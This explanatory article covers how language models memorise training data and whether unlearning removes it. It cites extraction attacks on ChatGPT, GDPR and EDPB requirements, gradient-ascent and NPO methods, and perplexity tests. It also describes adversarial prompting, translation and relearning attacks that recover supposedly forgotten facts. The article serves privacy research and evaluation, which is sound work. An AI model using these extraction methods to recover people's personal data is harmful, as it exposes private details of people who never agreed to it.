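Some people object that these attacks have little to do with how people use chatbots, and the measured rates support this objection. When Nasr and colleagues prompted GPT-3.5 Turbo with random snippets of Wikipedia instead of attacking it, only 0.02% of the tokens in its output belonged to copied passages of 50 tokens or more. In similar tests for the 2025 paper, about 0.3% of GPT-3.5's outputs and 1% of GPT-4's contained such a passage, while none from the chat version of Llama 2 70B did.

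At a rate of 0.02%, there is at most one copied passage in every 250,000 tokens, or one in every 500 replies of 500 tokens each. Random snippets are not typical requests, so the rate for ordinary users could be higher or lower. The studies of everyday prompts described at the start also found that long copies were rare. Most users will probably never see private details that the model has memorised about a stranger.

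At that rate, a service that writes a million replies would still produce about 2,000 copied passages, and a few could contain personal information. Rates for ordinary use are a poor guide to what a determined attacker can extract. The attack on ChatGPT increased the rate of copied text about 150-fold, and the people whose details it revealed had no way to prevent this.

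## Can unlearning remove what a model has memorised?

Safeguards can stop a chat service from revealing someone's phone number, but the number may still be in the model's weights. The surest way to remove it is to delete it from the training data and retrain the model from scratch, which is far too expensive to do for every request. Unlearning is a cheaper alternative that changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had not been trained on the chosen data.

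Unlearning can make memorised text much harder to extract in ordinary use, but recent tests suggest that many methods mostly hide the information and leave much of it in the model.

### What does the law require?

People usually discover that a model has memorised their details only after its release. *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models* (Jang, Yoon and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of Iruda, a South Korean chatbot that produced real people's home addresses and bank account numbers and faced a privacy case in 2021. By then, deleting the original record does not help. The computer scientist Shi Zenglin, interviewed by 王 (2026) in *删了聊天记录，大模型就真的忘了吗？*, explains that deleting a chat removes the stored conversation, but a model already trained on it may still reveal its contents.

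Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to have their personal data erased without undue delay. The right applies only on certain grounds, such as when an organisation no longer needs the data or processed it unlawfully, and it has exceptions, including one for freedom of expression. The article does not mention AI models, so it leaves open whether a model's weights contain personal data.

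The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection regulators, addressed that question in December 2024. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) rejects the idea that a model trained on personal data is always anonymous. To count as anonymous, a model has to meet two conditions for every person in its training data:

- The likelihood of extracting that person's data directly from the model is insignificant.
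- The likelihood of obtaining the data through queries, intentionally or not, is also insignificant.

Regulators have to consider all the means that someone is reasonably likely to use, including their cost and the time they take. Extraction research is therefore legally important, and the opinion cites the attacks on GPT-2 and ChatGPT. It states that passing tests against known attacks is evidence of resistance only to those attacks, but it does not specify how many attempts would make a leak "insignificant".

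The opinion suggests that a developer let people report memorised data, so that the developer can reproduce the problem and try unlearning. It lists this as a mitigating measure, separate from what the GDPR already requires. A developer therefore cannot assume that running an unlearning method fulfils an erasure request under Article 17.

Two sets of draft EDPB guidelines followed in 2026. *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* recommend collecting less personal data and filtering what remains. *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* were open for comment until 30 October. According to Chatzitheodorou, in *It's all 'relative'*, the same data can be anonymous for one organisation and personal for another under this draft, depending on the means each is likely to use to identify people. If regulators apply that to models, the same weights might be anonymous for a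 company that can only send queries but not for one that can inspect them.

### Reversing a training step

Jang and colleagues proposed the simplest unlearning method for language models, gradient ascent. It adds the gradient of the loss to the weights, where ordinary training subtracts it:

$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta_{\text{old}}+\eta\,\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}(x,\theta_{\text{old}})$$

Here x is the passage to forget, θ is the model's weights and η is the learning rate. Each step raises the loss on x, and therefore its perplexity.

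Gradient ascent pushes the right token's score down, and the push is still weakest when the model gives that token a high probability. The push is 0.01 for a memorised token with a probability of 0.99, and grows to 0.99 once the probability has fallen to 0.01. Gradient ascent therefore speeds up as it succeeds, whereas ordinary training slows down. It also has no natural stopping point, because the loss can rise without limit. If it runs too long, it keeps changing weights that the model needs for other text.

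Jang and colleagues therefore needed a rule for when to stop. They used two measures:

1. Memorisation accuracy is the share of tokens in the passage for which the model's first choice is right.
2. Extraction likelihood uses every possible prefix of the passage as a prompt, with greedy decoding. It is the average share of 10-token sequences in the model's continuation that also occur in the rest of the passage.

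As a simple matched comparison, they measured memorisation accuracy and extraction likelihood on 10,000 unseen passages from the Pile, and stopped unlearning once the forgotten text scored no higher than the unseen average on either measure. For GPT-Neo 2.7B, these averages were 34.0% for memorisation accuracy and 5.5% for extraction likelihood.

The researchers tested the method on 200-token passages from the Pile that were known to be fairly easy to extract. The table shows the results before and after forgetting 32 passages at once, averaged over five sets:

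| | 125M model | 1.3B model | 2.7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction likelihood | 30.9% → 1.0% | 67.6% → 1.9% | 70.4% → 1.6% |
| Memorisation accuracy | 77.4% → 27.4% | 92.2% → 30.4% | 93.4% → 31.0% |
| Accuracy on nine language tests | 43.4% → 39.9% | 49.8% → 49.7% | 52.3% → 51.9% |
| Dialogue score | 9.4 → 2.6 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 11.5 → 11.1 |
| Perplexity on unseen Pile text | 17.8 → 577.6 | 11.5 → 15.8 | 10.4 → 17.9 |

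After unlearning, the largest model kept most of its abilities, but the smallest could barely hold a conversation. Perplexity on unseen text rose for every model, even where test scores hardly changed. Jang and colleagues suggest that gradient ascent flattens the model's probabilities, usually without changing which token is most likely.

Forgetting more passages at once lowered accuracy more. Forgetting 128 at once lowered the 2.7B model's average accuracy from 52.3% to about 44%, but forgetting them in four batches of 32 avoided nearly all of the loss. The loss also depended on the type of text. In the 1.3B model, forgetting eight passages of Enron emails lowered accuracy by 0.4 percentage points, compared with 4.5 points for eight passages from patents. This is encouraging for privacy, because lists of email addresses are closer than patents to what people want removed.

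Unlearning 32 passages also took about four million times less computation than the researchers estimated for training a similar model from scratch.

The stopping rule applies to the average of the 32 passages, so one of them could still be easy to extract when the process ends. It also relies on greedy decoding, which can miss text that repeated sampling would recover.

Unlearning may also affect people who did not ask for it. Jang and colleagues warn of this, citing earlier work on images, and *A Study of Privacy-preserving Language Modeling Approaches* (2025) repeats the warning. In experiments by Borkar and colleagues, deleting some email addresses exposed other addresses, so a developer should check for this effect after unlearning.

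### How do newer methods differ?

Many newer methods try to limit the damage. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) multiplies each gradient ascent step by a weight that shrinks as the text becomes less likely:

$$w=\frac{2p^{\beta}}{p^{\beta}+p_{\text{ref}}^{\beta}}$$

Here p is the probability the model now gives the text, p_ref is the probability the original model gave it, and β controls how quickly the weight w shrinks. At the start the two probabilities are equal, so w is 1. With β = 0.1, w falls to about 0.18 once the text is ten billion times less likely than it was under the original model. The steps therefore get smaller, whereas plain gradient ascent would continue at full strength.

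Other methods include SimNPO, a simplified version of NPO, and AltPO, which also rewards the model for giving a plausible alternative answer. RMU changes the model's internal activity when it processes the text to be forgotten. Prompt-based methods add something to the input, such as examples with wrong answers, but leave the weights unchanged, so they cannot remove anything from the model.

Shi's team developed an unlearning method for models that process images as well as text. They train one set of weight changes to make the model answer "I don't know" to questions about the private data, and another on a small sample of knowledge the model should keep. They then discard large changes from the first set that conflict with the second, and merge the rest into the model.

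A good forgetting score means little if the model has stopped working. In *On the Robustness of Machine Unlearning for Vision-Language Models* (2026), gradient ascent, an older unlearning method, scored 100% on forgetting and 0% on the knowledge the model was meant to keep. When asked where someone lived, the model repeated a single word, and it gave the same word when asked about the hair colour of a person in a photograph. It revealed nothing private, so a test that counted only leaks would have given it an excellent score.

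### What can perplexity show about forgetting?

Suppose a model has memorised Anna Kowalska's phone number, which has ten random digits with one token each. A model that had never seen the number would give it a perplexity of 10, so that is the target. These are some invented results:

| Model and prompt | Perplexity of the number | Chance per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning, original prompt | 1.1 | 39% |
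| Weak unlearning, original prompt | 4 | 1 in a million |
| Apparently successful unlearning, original prompt | 10 | 1 in 10 billion |
| Excessive unlearning, original prompt | 300 | 1 in 6 × 10²⁴ |
| Apparently successful unlearning, different prompt | 1.3 | 7% |

At a perplexity of 4, an attacker is unlikely to get the number by sampling, but the model is still about 10,000 times as likely to produce it as a random guess would be, so it still contains information about the number.

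Unlearning that raises a private number's perplexity to 300 can reveal the number. If the correct digit has a probability of about 0.003 at every position, someone who can see the token probabilities could recover the number by picking the least likely digit each time. Even without that attack, an unusually high perplexity shows that someone tried to make the model unlearn the number, because a model that had never seen it would not normally give its digits such low probabilities.

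A tester hopes to find a perplexity of 10, but that result applies only to the prompt they used, and they can't try every prompt. In the last row, the same model has a 7% chance of giving the number after a different prompt, such as the start of Anna's email signature.

An average perplexity of 10 across a ten-digit number can also hide digits that are still easy to predict. Unlearning might make the first digit extremely unlikely but leave the other nine at a perplexity of 1.1. An attacker could then try adding each possible first digit to the prompt, and with the right one the model would produce the other nine 42% of the time. A tester should therefore check each digit separately.

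Ordinary prose has no exact target, so the tester has to compare it with similar unseen text, but unlearning can also change the model's perplexity on that text. After unlearning, the smallest GPT-Neo model had a perplexity of 578 on unseen text. If that model had a perplexity of 20 on a letter it was supposed to have forgotten, the score would look normal by the original model's standards but suspiciously low for the damaged model.

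Despite these limits, perplexity can reveal traces of a fact that a model no longer gives when questioned. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) describes models that learned a series of facts and then failed to answer questions about some of the older ones correctly. When training had repeated a fact in the same words, the models kept about 69% of the increase in that statement's log-probability, even though they no longer answered any test question about the fact correctly. Their wrong answers mostly gave the newest fact they had learned. The models forgot these facts without any unlearning method being applied, but the result shows that a wrong answer is weak evidence of erasure.

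### Can the right prompt bring the data back?

In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Microsoft and the University of Massachusetts tested whether unlearning can remove what a model has memorised. Microsoft published a summary on 30 November, *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (Hughes, 2026).

The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on all of TOFU, a benchmark of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 fictitious authors. They then used six methods to try to remove what the model had learned about some of those authors. In the main attack test, they targeted two authors, with 20 questions about each.

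The standard measure, forget quality, is the p-value of a statistical test that compares the treated model with one trained only on the other authors. A score near 1 means that the test found no clear difference. A test with only 40 questions can easily miss a difference, so a high score is limited evidence that unlearning worked.

The two prompt-based methods did badly on this measure as the number of forgotten authors grew, so Gupta and colleagues attacked only the other four. A second language model wrote prompts in eight styles, such as role play, appeals to authority and unfinished sentences, and rewrote those that failed. A third model compared each response with the correct answer and gave it a leakage score from 0 to 1. Any score above 0.2 counted as a successful attack.

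| Unlearning method | Forget quality | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | not applicable | 87.5% |
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% |

These percentages suggest that unlearning hardly helped, but they probably overstate how much the models retained. A person who checked ten responses agreed with the automatic judge on only seven. In two of the other three, the judge had marked a plausible but wrong answer as a leak.

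Some correct answers may also have been guesses. In the paper's main example, a prompt made a model output the birthplace of the author Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti. The answer was Kuwait City, which anyone might guess from the name.

A fairer test would run the same attacks on a model that had never trained on the two authors. If 70% of attacks on that model succeeded, NPO would have removed 14.7 of the 17.5 percentage points that came from training, or 84%. If 10% succeeded, the share removed would be 19%. The published figures show that forget quality is a poor guide to how a model behaves under attack, but they are compatible with either case, so they don't show how much information remained.

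Simply translating the questions into seven other languages recovered far less, with leaks in 2.95% of responses. The test found no leaks in Arabic, Hindi or Japanese, but it measured how many words a response shared with the correct answer. If the correct answers were in English, it would have missed most correct responses in those three languages. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) reports that forgetting often carries over between closely related languages but can be much weaker across distant languages and scripts.

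### Is the data still in the weights?

Relearning tests can give stronger evidence. After unlearning, the tester fine-tunes the model on some of the facts it was supposed to forget, then asks about others that can't be inferred from them. If the model answers correctly, it must have retained those other facts after unlearning.

In 2024, Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger tested whether information could be recovered from models after unlearning. Their models regained 88% of the accuracy they had before unlearning, according to a Chinese news report, 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026).

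The same report covers research that Anthropic published on 25 November 2026. The researchers examined 23 models that had undergone unlearning of cybersecurity knowledge. On ordinary multiple-choice questions, some scored close to 25%, the score expected from guessing. The researchers then removed the letters A to D and compared the probabilities that each model gave to the full text of the four answers. Of the 23 models, 14 still gave the correct answer the highest probability on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.

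The researchers also compared models' internal activity before and after unlearning. Each model had about 460,000 neurons, and in several models, resetting a few dozen of them to their earlier state made some suppressed answers the most likely again. For two other unlearning methods, removing a single direction from the model's internal activity raised the share of questions on which the correct answer ranked first from 32–47% to 72–84%.

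*Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) reports a similar result for facts about people. Its researchers estimated how unlearning shifts a model's internal activity, then used that shift to recover forgotten answers from the treated model. They based the estimate on authors other than those the model was made to forget, so the recovered facts must have come from the model itself.

Cybersecurity knowledge appears in many documents, so it may be harder to remove than one person's phone number. In their experiments, Ghosal and colleagues also found random strings easier to isolate than ordinary prose. These results are therefore reason for caution about current methods, but they don't prove that a private detail can't be removed.

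Even after a model has forgotten a fact, that fact may be easy to work out from others the model still holds. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) found that related facts, including those the model gives with low confidence, can greatly reduce the effect of unlearning. For example, a model that has forgotten where someone works might still give their job title and the address of their office.

### Removal and suppression are different aims

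*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) argues that people use "unlearning" for two different aims: removal, which takes the effect of certain data out of the model's weights, and suppression, which stops the model from producing certain information. A method can achieve either one without the other.

If a model has memorised Anna Kowalska's email address from her web page, retraining it without that page completely removes the page's influence, but the model may still guess the address from her name. A filter that blocks the address only suppresses it in the output.

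The distinction matches the two conditions in the EDPB's opinion quite closely. Suppression can reduce the chance of obtaining personal data through queries, but the EDPB notes that such measures may have no effect on direct extraction by someone with access to the model. To claim that a model is anonymous, a developer has to address both risks.

*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, concludes that no standard evaluation reliably shows whether a model has forgotten the data or only suppresses it. It adds that common benchmarks use fixed questions, while a real attacker can adapt to the developer's unlearning method.

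### When is unlearning still useful?

Imperfect unlearning can still protect people. In the phone number example, weak unlearning cut the chance of a leak from 39% to one in a million per attempt. At that rate, almost no ordinary user would see the number, and limits on repeated prompts would make it harder for attackers to extract. In the hospital tests by Szep and colleagues, unlearning removed about four-fifths of the extra correct names that fine-tuning had produced.

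How well unlearning protects memorised text depends on how much access someone has to the model. Someone using a chat service can try clever prompts but usually cannot reset neurons or alter the model's internal activity. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can do all of these things and can also fine-tune it. The developer cannot update copies that people have already downloaded.

Unlearning is therefore most useful as a quick response for a model that stays on the developer's own servers. The developer can apply it soon after a request, test it with prompts other than the original one, and leave the person's data out of the next model. Dealing with requests before training begins is easier still. The EDPB suggests that developers wait for a reasonable period between collecting a dataset and using it, so that people can exercise their rights while deleting a record from the dataset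 is still enough.
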